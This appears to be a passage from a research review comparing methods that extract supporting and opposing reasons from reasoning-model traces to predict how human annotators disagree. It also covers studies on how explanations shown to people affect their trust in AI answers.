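The direct-ranking scores with R1's explanations follow the same pattern elsewhere, though the size of the improvement varies enormously:

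| Dataset | Judge | None | Directly generated | Raw trace | Extracted | Refined support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VariErr NLI | Qwen | 0.497 | 0.514 | 0.513 | 0.569 | 0.605 |
| VariErr NLI | Llama | 0.407 | 0.150 | 0.414 | 0.418 | 0.465 |
| VariErr NLI | Mistral | 0.480 | 0.421 | 0.471 | 0.486 | 0.494 |
| Social IQa | Qwen | 0.545 | 0.458 | 0.545 | 0.561 | 0.650 |
| Social IQa | Llama | 0.422 | 0.256 | 0.443 | 0.454 | 0.511 |
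| Social IQa | Mistral | 0.064 | 0.319 | 0.556 | 0.569 | 0.668 |
| CommonsenseQA | Qwen | 0.540 | 0.558 | 0.505 | 0.596 | 0.611 |
| CommonsenseQA | Llama | 0.481 | 0.433 | 0.466 | 0.484 | 0.518 |

Refined support has the highest score in every row. Directly generated explanations scored lower than no explanations in five of the eight rows, and much lower for Llama on VariErr NLI. Part of extraction's lead over direct generation therefore comes from direct generation often lowering the score. Compared with no explanations, refined support improves the VariErr NLI score by between 0.014 (Mistral) and 0.108 (Qwen).

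Mistral's improvement on Social IQa is probably the least informative result in the table, although it looks like the strongest. With no explanations, its direct rankings were almost unrelated to people's (0.064). On the same questions, it scored 0.498 with the first-token method and 0.466 with ratings, so it could partly distinguish better options from worse ones and seems to have had trouble producing a ranked list. Any added text that discussed the options might have helped it produce one.

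Mistral's ratings on CommonsenseQA are a better indication of how the explanations affect its judgments. Tau rose from 0.402 without explanations to 0.589 with R1's raw trace and 0.613 with refined support. The raw trace alone accounted for most of this improvement, and extraction added little.

### The way of asking matters as much

On Social IQa, without explanations, the Qwen judge reached a tau of 0.545 when it ranked the options directly and 0.657 when it rated them one at a time. Switching to ratings thus helped slightly more than adding the best explanations to the direct-ranking prompt, which raised tau to 0.650. Adding refined support to the rating prompt raised tau to 0.700, a gain of 0.04, compared with the 0.10 gain from explanations in direct ranking.

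On VariErr NLI, ratings performed worst. Qwen's baseline was 0.319 with ratings, 0.462 with the first-token method and 0.497 with direct ranking. Chen and colleagues recommend choosing the method that resembles the original annotation, using ratings where people rated the options and either the first-token method or direct ranking where they chose between labels. They found direct ranking the most dependable across datasets, despite Mistral's 0.064.

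A better order also doesn't imply accurate numbers. On VariErr NLI, the researchers measured the total variation distance between the judge's label shares P and the human shares H:

TVD = ½ × Σ |P(x) − H(x)|

The error in the judge's estimate is the amount of probability that would have to move from one label to another for the estimate to match how people split. For Qwen, it was 0.278 without explanations, 0.260 with refined support from R1 and 0.245 with human explanations. The judge ranked the labels noticeably better after reading the statements, but its estimate was nearly as far off as before.

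For ratings, the corresponding measure is R², the share of the variation in human ratings that the judge's ratings account for. Refined support raised R² from 0.13 to 0.32 for Qwen on Social IQa and from −1.08 to −0.13 for Mistral. A negative R² means that the judge's ratings were less accurate than giving every option the average human rating.

### Do opposing statements hurt?

In their conference slides, Chen and colleagues say that support alone "consistently outperformed" support and opposition together. In the paper they add that opposing statements alone make the results worse. The scores for R1's refined statements support the first claim better than the second:

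| Dataset | Judge | None | Opposition only | Both | Support only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VariErr NLI | Qwen | 0.497 | 0.490 | 0.571 | 0.605 |
| VariErr NLI | Llama | 0.407 | 0.410 | 0.452 | 0.465 |
| VariErr NLI | Mistral | 0.480 | 0.465 | 0.496 | 0.494 |
| Social IQa | Qwen | 0.545 | 0.590 | 0.637 | 0.650 |
| Social IQa | Llama | 0.422 | 0.357 | 0.489 | 0.511 |
| Social IQa | Mistral | 0.064 | 0.522 | 0.621 | 0.668 |
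| CommonsenseQA | Qwen | 0.540 | 0.550 | 0.610 | 0.611 |
| CommonsenseQA | Llama | 0.481 | 0.449 | 0.512 | 0.518 |

Support alone scores higher than the combination in seven of these eight rows, all except Mistral on VariErr NLI. The results for QwQ's traces include another exception, with Llama scoring 0.544 on Social IQa with both stances and 0.532 with support alone. Many of the differences are tiny. Qwen's gap of 0.013 on Social IQa amounts to two or three of the 375 pairs of options in the dataset's 125 questions.

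Opposing statements alone beat the baseline in four of the eight rows and fell short of it in the other four. With the Qwen judge, they raised tau on Social IQa and slightly lowered it on VariErr NLI, though only in direct ranking. On VariErr NLI, the same statements raised tau from 0.462 to 0.479 with the first-token method and from 0.319 to 0.378 with ratings. Opposing statements therefore don't consistently lower tau, but they are usually less useful to a judge than supporting ones, and adding them to the supporting ones seldom helps.

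Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. Many rejections are vague, as an earlier section described, and clearly stated support may influence judges more strongly. They didn't test the two separately, but their results give some evidence for the second. On Social IQa, R1's opposing statements raised Qwen's tau by 0.045 and lowered Llama's by 0.065. The text was the same for both models, so vagueness alone can't account for the difference.

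Opposing statements might add so little because they repeat the supporting ones. A comparison that supports one option can appear again as opposition to another, which gives the judge no new information. If this is common, removing the opposing statements loses little content. Reasons against an option could still help a person who wants to know why someone rejected it.

Researchers could separate these possibilities by rewriting vague rejections as explicit ones and leaving everything else unchanged. If clearer rejections helped every judge, the problem would be in the traces. When a clause appears under two options, researchers could also remove it from one and see whether the value of opposition rises.

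### Counting the reasons instead of reading them

A judge can benefit from the explanations without understanding them, for example by ranking an option with eight reasons above one with two. In the hand-divided Ash trace, ranking the options by their number of supporting statements would give exactly the reverse of the human order. Over hundreds of questions, the counts may still be informative on average, since a model probably writes more about more plausible options.

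This matters for the comparison with direct generation, which can produce a long list even for an implausible option. The counts then carry little information, or make the options look about equally likely when they aren't. Extraction's higher tau (0.605, compared with 0.514 for generation) may come from better reasons, more informative counts, or both. Giving the judge the same number of statements for each option would show how much of the gap is due to content. Another control would be to keep the counts but replace the statements with ones from unrelated questions.

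The human explanations on VariErr NLI have a more serious version of the same problem. The four annotators wrote one explanation for each label they chose. If three of them chose neutral and one chose contradiction, the judge receives three explanations for neutral and one for contradiction, which reveals a vote count that is also part of the target. The four annotators account for a third of the human distribution if Chen and colleagues gave the three groups of annotators equal weight, but only 4 out of 109 if they pooled all the individual annotators. Either way, 0.741 does not measure the effect of good reasons alone. It would be easy to rerun the test with the four annotators' labels removed from the target.

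The human score is also not an upper limit. On VariErr NLI, Llama scored 0.439 with the human explanations and 0.465 with R1's refined support. Mistral scored 0.499 with the human explanations and 0.543 with QwQ's. On Social IQa and CommonsenseQA, human comments even lowered the Qwen judge's scores below its baseline, to 0.405 and 0.451. People had written those comments as feedback on questions that were hard to judge, and many are vague and only loosely tied to an option. Chen and colleagues see the contrast with VariErr NLI as further evidence that structure matters, but it is equally consistent with an effect of the vote tally, which only VariErr NLI provides.

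### Small judges and a much larger writer

R1 has about 660 billion parameters, while the judges have 7 or 8 billion. A weak judge could improve just by learning which answer a much stronger model prefers, regardless of the reasons. The raw trace states R1's answer but barely helped the Qwen judge on VariErr NLI, which counts against this as a complete explanation. But when Chen and colleagues swapped traces between models, they found that the last lines largely determined which option came first, and sentences like "I think the best answer is B" can easily end up among the extracted support. The judge experiments lack a baseline prompt that gives R1's answer or ranking without any reasons.

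The same explanations also help some judges much more than others. On VariErr NLI, human explanations raised tau by 0.244 for Qwen, 0.033 for Llama and 0.020 for Mistral. The test therefore measures how well an explanation suits the judge as much as how good it is, so scores from different judges aren't comparable.

Using a larger judge would be sensible, but it may not solve the problem. A strong model might rank the options well without the explanations, leaving little room for them to help. It might also be no better than a smaller one at anticipating disagreement.

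### Reasoning models that predict disagreement badly

Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, found that reasoning models were worse at predicting how people would split on contested items, which seems to conflict with all this.

They compared three kinds of reasoning. The first came from models trained using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answers to problems such as mathematics and coding. These models included R1 and smaller models derived from it. The other two kinds came from models trained with human feedback (RLHF), which answered either immediately or after a prompt to think step by step. Paired RLVR and RLHF models shared a base model, so the comparison mostly isolates the effect of the later training. The experiment covered 60 setups in total, because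 each kind of reasoning was tested at five model sizes, with and without worked examples in the prompt, and with two ways of expressing the prediction.

The tasks were hate speech detection, three questions about the emotions in a post, and which of two chatbot answers is more helpful. Each has two possible labels, so a model only has to predict the share of people who would choose one of them. The main measure is the average gap between the true share p and the predicted share p̂:

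error = (1/N) × Σ |p − p̂|

If 40% of annotators call a post hateful and the model predicts 15%, the error for that post is 0.25. The researchers also tested whether models could predict which items would divide annotators. They correlated p(1 − p) with p̂(1 − p̂), where p is the annotators' share and p̂ is the model's prediction of it. Both quantities are largest at an even split.

On 200 items per task where people strongly disagreed, the RLVR models came closer to the human shares in only 18% of 50 matched comparisons. On randomly chosen items, they had the smaller error in 62% of comparisons but the better correlation in only 40%. Extending their reasoning by replacing its end with the word "Wait" rarely helped significantly.

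Among the RLHF models, thinking step by step reduced the error on contested items in 70% of comparisons, so reasoning itself doesn't explain the larger errors of the R1-type models. The averages for prompts without worked examples are consistent with this. On all five tasks, R1-type models had larger errors than RLHF models that reasoned first, but on four of the five they had smaller errors than RLHF models that answered immediately.

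Ni and colleagues then read 40 items on which R1 and DeepSeek V3 made different predictions. In 85% of cases, R1, the RLVR model, concentrated on the annotation guidelines and assumed that everyone would apply them the same way, while V3, the RLHF model, considered people with different backgrounds. They suggest that training on problems with a single right answer may encourage R1's approach. Forty items from one pair of models is weak evidence for a general cause, but the pattern fits the main result.

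### How both findings can hold

In Ni and colleagues' study, the reasoning model itself must predict how people's choices will be distributed across the options. In Chen and colleagues' study, R1 reasons toward one answer without predicting this distribution, and another model uses pieces of its trace to rank the options. R1 could therefore write good reasons for several options, as it does in the Ash trace, even if it were poor at estimating how many people would choose each one.

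The studies also use different measures and baselines. Ni and colleagues would count a predicted 90–10 split as a large error if the true split were 55–45, but the same prediction would be correct in a ranking because the options are in the same order. Chen and colleagues compare against a small judge with no explanations, which is much easier to beat than a full-sized model reasoning step by step.

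Still, given Ni and colleagues' results, the CoT2EL comparison lacks a useful condition. Chen and colleagues took traces only from R1 and QwQ, and used the corresponding base models to write direct explanations. They didn't test extracting statements from DeepSeek V3's step-by-step reasoning. If RLHF models' reasoning takes more account of how different people would see a question, it might contain a wider range of reasons and produce a better ranking. It would also be useful to test how well R1 ranks the options itself, to see whether extraction recovers information that is missing from R1's own judgment.

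Ni and colleagues also found that larger models were better at predicting the majority label in 87% of 30 settings, but better at matching the human split on contested items in only 57%. Small models fine-tuned on thousands of human annotations beat the best prompted model on contested items in four of the five tasks. On the chatbot comparison, for instance, one fine-tuned model had an error of 0.094, compared with 0.180 for the best prompted model. If the aim is only to predict how people will split, and enough labels exist, training a model on those labels may well work better than giving reasons to a judge.

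The form of the request mattered in this study as well. In 98% of comparisons on contested items, asking for a percentage gave a smaller error in predicting the split than sampling ten answers and counting them. Sampling was usually better for predicting the majority label.

### The same label for different reasons

The extracted statements could differ from people's actual reasons even if a judge who reads them ranks the options exactly as people do. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows how often people who choose the same label give different reasons for it.

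They sorted every explanation in VariErr NLI and LiveNLI into one of eight categories. "Absence of mention", for example, covers explanations saying that the premise doesn't provide some piece of information, and "inferential knowledge" covers those that draw on what is usually true in the world. One trained annotator did the sorting, and a second, who independently categorised 100 explanations from each dataset, agreed well with the first (a kappa of 0.79 for VariErr NLI and 0.83 for LiveNLI). The researchers then followed four annotators in each dataset and checked how often two people's explanations of the same item fell into the same category:

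| Labels chosen by the four annotators | Same category, VariErr NLI | Same category, LiveNLI |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 76% | 62% |
| Three against one | 60% | 56% |
| Two against two | 56% | 60% |
| Three different labels | 50% | 54% |

Even when all four chose the same label, about a quarter of the pairs in VariErr NLI and more than a third in LiveNLI gave different kinds of reason. In LiveNLI, agreement on the label only weakly predicts agreement on the reasoning. The reasons probably overlap less than these figures suggest, since two explanations in the same broad category can make different points.

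One item appears in both datasets. In its premise, an author began with hunches about what can go wrong in agency management and about what evidence would support or contradict them. The hypothesis is that the hunches weren't realistic. In LiveNLI, three of the four annotators chose contradiction. One argued that authors usually know something about their topic, another argued that the author had evidence for the hunches, and the third wrote only, "It was not stated that the hunches were unrealistic." The fourth chose neutral but gave much the same reason as the third, that the text doesn't state whether the hunches were realistic.

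For this item, a judge that ranks contradiction first gets full credit against the LiveNLI labels, whichever of the three reasons it has read. An extraction that found only the argument about authors' expertise would score as well as one that found all three, and so would a bad argument that led the judge to rank contradiction first. The score also depends on who the annotators are. In VariErr NLI, three of the four annotators chose neutral and one chose contradiction, so a ranking that matches one dataset's annotators reverses the top two labels for the other's.

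Hong and colleagues found that when two annotators gave the same kind of reason, they usually chose the same label. This link was stronger than the one from shared labels to shared reasons, which is encouraging for reason-based research. Individual annotators also clearly favored different kinds of reasons. One LiveNLI annotator relied on inferential knowledge in 54% of explanations and another in only 16%. A trace that contains just one kind of argument for a label may therefore represent some of the people who chose it and miss the others.

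Testing whether the extracted reasons are the ones people hold requires comparing them with reasons people gave. VariErr NLI and LiveNLI make this possible because the people who chose each label also explained their choice. A researcher could sort the extracted statements into the same eight categories and check, for each label, how many of the categories found in the human explanations also appear in the trace. A more demanding test would show each annotator the extracted reasons for a label they had chosen and ask which ones they had in mind, which they would merely accept and which they reject. For Social IQa and CommonsenseQA, researchers would first have to collect reasons, because the raters gave every option a number but seldom explained it.

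## Showing readers the reasons for and against an answer

Opposing statements seldom helped the language models that acted as judges in Chen and colleagues' experiments. A person deciding whether to trust an answer may need those statements more, because someone who sees only support for the model's choice has little reason to doubt that choice when it is wrong. Several experiments have tested whether evidence on both sides helps people decide, with mixed results, but none used statements extracted from a trace for every option.

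### Evidence without a recommendation

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) describes two friends who help with difficult decisions. Bluster says which choice is right and defends it. Prudence asks what you are considering, then gives evidence for and against it. In a poll during a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster.

Miller argues that most decision aids work like Bluster, and that people tend either to ignore their recommendations or to follow them even when they are wrong. Miller's alternative, called evaluative AI, presents evidence for and against each option and usually makes no recommendation. For example, a tool for diagnosing skin lesions might narrow seven conditions down to three. A doctor who selects basal cell carcinoma would see that the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support this diagnosis, while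 its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent colour change count against it. The doctor could examine the other two conditions in the same way. CoT2EL's output already has nearly this layout.

Miller recommends this approach for medium- or high-stakes decisions when people have time to explore. It probably takes more mental effort, and people who ignore recommendations may ignore evidence too. The poll isn't much reassurance, because Miller also cites a study in which people least liked the designs that best protected them from wrong advice.

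### Tests of the proposal

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, had 302 people judge whether each of 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. A simple statistical model also predicted the prices, and it was wrong for half of the houses. One group saw the prediction and the evidence about it. A second saw only that evidence. The third saw the evidence for and against each of the three prices, without the prediction.

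The evidence consisted of a weight for each feature of the house:

woe(h | xᵢ) = log [ P(xᵢ | h) / P(xᵢ | not h) ]

Here h is a price level and xᵢ is a feature, such as the age of the house. If old houses are twice as common among cheap houses as among the rest, being old adds log 2 to the evidence for a low price. Negative weights count against an option.

| | Prediction and its evidence | Its evidence only | Evidence for every option |
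|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Brier score | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |

The Brier score measures the squared gap between people's stated confidence and the correct answer, so lower is better. The group shown evidence for every option scored significantly better than the other two groups (p = 0.016 and p = 0.003) and took no longer. This is the best evidence here for showing reasons for each option, although the improvement is small.

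The display could also mislead. For one house, all the evidence supported a medium price and strong evidence counted against a high one. Everyone chose medium, but the price was high. Reasons extracted from a trace can mislead in the same way, and they also may not show what the model's answer is based on. The weights in Le and colleagues' model do show this, because the model predicts the option with the largest total weight.

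*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) later reported less favourable results. In the study, 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. The simulated AI assistance was right 70% of the time. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the five conditions. People who explored evidence without a recommendation took the longest, at 48.5 seconds, compared with 28.9 seconds for those given a plain recommendation.

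The designs did differ in how much evidence people needed before they said that a theme was present. Benk and Miller measured this with

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

where H is the share of real themes that people accepted, F is the share of false ones they accepted, and Z converts each share to a position on the normal curve. A higher c means more reluctance to say yes. Compared with having no AI, a recommendation lowered c by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Evidence without a recommendation lowered it by 0.09, which wasn't significant.

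Without AI, people were very reluctant to say yes, with a starting value of 1.16 where zero is neutral. The recommendations moved them closer to neutral, a shift Benk and Miller call a "hidden bias". Whether the shift is harmful depends on whether false alarms are worse than misses.

Adding a reason for a second option may do little to improve accuracy if the AI's recommendation stays on screen. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) tested this with four-option law school admission questions and about 100 people per condition. Accuracy did not differ significantly between people who saw an argument for only the AI's first choice and people who also saw one for its second choice (p = 0.68).

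### Arguing for and against one answer

Some researchers instead show one answer with arguments for and against it. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on true-or-false claims, comparing ordinary one-sided explanations with arguments for both verdicts. GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations, and each condition had 16 people. When the one-sided explanation was wrong, people were right 35% of the time with that explanation and 56% with arguments for both verdicts. When the one-sided explanation was right, their accuracy was 87% with that explanation and 73% with both arguments. Both differences were significant.

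The overall benefit therefore depends on how often the model is wrong. If w is the share of wrong explanations, showing both sides gains 21 points on those and loses 14 points on the rest, so it helps overall only when

21w > 14(1 − w), or w > 0.4

GPT-3.5 was wrong on 22% of the claims, so by this estimate the one-sided explanations would have given better overall accuracy. With a more accurate model, this advantage grows unless two-sided explanations also improve.

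Readers often noticed when GPT-3.5 couldn't argue for one side. In 26.9% of the cases where they explained their decision, both texts supported the same verdict. An empty list in an extraction might give readers a similar clue, but it could also just mean that the model was confident and wrote little about the alternatives.

### Five ways to present an AI's answer

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, came closer to the subject by including raw reasoning traces. They recruited high school graduates and showed each person eight difficult problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. DeepSeek R1 had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Participants decided whether each answer was right and earned $0.25 for every correct judgment. There were five conditions, with 25 people in each:

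| Shown with the answer | Accepted answers that were wrong | Precision | Recall | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons on both sides | 40.9% | 59.1% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |
| Raw trace | 41.9% | 57.9% | 76.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Reasons in favour only | 43.9% | 56.2% | 75.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Summary of the trace | 43.6% | 55.4% | 64.6% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Nothing | 47.3% | 53.3% | 60.9% | 54.2% | 53.8% |

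Precision is the share of accepted answers that were right, and recall is the share of right answers that people accepted. The first column, which Palod and colleagues call false trust, should equal 100% minus precision, but it is off by as much as one percentage point because the figures come from separate tables that differ slightly.

Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that two-sided reasons are "the only condition that genuinely improves" people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The raw trace gave the same accuracy as two-sided reasons, and people who saw a summary also accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw no explanation. False trust was highest with no explanation, although the paper says that traces and one-sided reasons significantly increased it over the baseline.

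The paper reports no significance tests or confidence intervals for these comparisons. If the roughly 190 judgments per condition are treated as independent, the 6.6-point accuracy gain from two-sided reasons over no explanation has a rough 95% interval from about −3 to 17 points. The interval for the reduction in false trust also includes zero. Because each person judged several answers, the true intervals are probably wider. Detecting a 6.6-point gain reliably would take nearly 900 independent judgments per condition, or about 110 people judging eight answers each.

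The advantage also wasn't consistent across participants. People who said they might solve a problem with more time did best with two-sided reasons (64.0% accuracy, compared with 61.7% for the trace). Those who said they couldn't solve it did slightly better with the trace (58.9%) than with two-sided reasons (56.7%). Showing both sides may help modestly, but the data don't establish that it does.

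A neat list of extracted reasons could easily seem more helpful than the trace it came from without improving anyone's judgment. In 83.0% of cases, participants said that one-sided reasons helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the raw trace. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written the one-sided reasons afterwards, so they couldn't show how R1 reached its answer. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged only 55.8% correctly.

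The two-sided reasons in this study also differ from option-specific explanations because V3 wrote them afterwards too, and only about R1's one answer. The prompt required objections even when the answer was right. In one example, R1 had evaluated an integral correctly, and the objections listed mistakes someone might make, such as forgetting a factor of ½. An extraction program would record an objection only if the trace contained one, which might make its objections more informative, but nobody in this study saw extracted objections.

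### Can readers tell which step mattered?

A reader who sees a list of reasons will wonder which one decided the answer. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people could do a simpler task, recognising which sentence in a trace had influenced a later sentence.

The researchers took traces by R1 and Qwen3-32B for school mathematics problems. They removed one sentence at a time and had the model write a later sentence again without random sampling. They counted the removed sentence as influential if the later sentence's meaning changed substantially. Eighty people then answered 50 questions, each with one influential sentence and three that made no difference. Participants also saw how the later sentence would begin without the influential one.

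People chose correctly 29.0% of the time on average, compared with 25% for guessing, and the best score was 48%. Education, experience with AI and time spent on a question made no detectable difference. The most popular choice was right on only about 40% of questions. Accuracy was below chance for Qwen3's traces, at 20.9%, and 37.8% for R1's.

One question shows why the task is hard. James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without that sentence the model started planning what to find first. An obvious wrong choice is the earlier sentence that restates the distance.

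The distance also appears in the problem itself, so the model still had it after the restatement was deleted. A sentence can therefore contain a fact the model needs and still count as having no influence. The experiment is better evidence that people can't predict the effect of deleting a sentence than that they misunderstand the argument. It also tested effects on a later sentence in the trace, not on the final answer. Still, a reader who assumes that the most convincing reason in a list led to the answer is relying on the kind of intuition that failed in this experiment.

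### Rules for displaying extracted reasons

None of these studies compared layouts for extracted statements, so any rules for display are inferences. For the Ash question, a cautious display might look like this, with numbers for the units in the hand-divided trace:

| Option | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| A, relieved | "Passing the test might take away that anxiety." (2) | "Relieved is possible, but maybe the primary feeling is accomplishment." (10–11) |
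| B, accomplished | "If Ash worked hard to retake and pass, then feeling accomplished makes sense." (9) | No statement found in the trace |
| C, proud | "Proud could also be there" (12) | "but maybe B is more directly related to the effort and success" (13) |

Each number should link to the statement's place in the trace, so that readers can check the surrounding text for conditions and retractions. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) offers some indirect support, finding that explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while sources made them rely less on incorrect ones. A link to the trace is a weaker safeguard than an outside source, because it shows only that the model wrote the statement. The study also found that people relied less on incorrect answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies, so a display shouldn't hide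 contradictions in the trace.

Empty cells need a label because readers are bad at noticing what is missing. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each read one chain of reasoning about a moral scenario. They reported an error in 69.0% of chains with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but only 39.4% of those that left out an important step. They also reported an error in 15.5% of sound chains. A program can find a missing option more easily than a missing step, since it only has to count the statements. The label should read "no statement found", because the trace may contain one that the program missed, and good reasons may exist that the model never wrote.

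The display should keep words such as "might" and "maybe". Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the chains, and readers reported errors in 50.4% of hedged chains and 40.5% of confident ones.

The display shouldn't present the listed statements as the cause of the answer. "Statements about B in the trace" is an accurate heading, whereas "Why the model chose B" implies a cause that extraction can't establish. Keeping the statements in trace order is a safer default than sorting them by how convincing they sound, which would encourage the mistake that Levy and colleagues observed.

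A reader who is checking the model's answer needs to see it, but Le and colleagues' results are a reason to withhold it at first from a reader who is choosing between the options. When the answer is withheld, the display also has to leave out unit 14, "I think the best answer is B."
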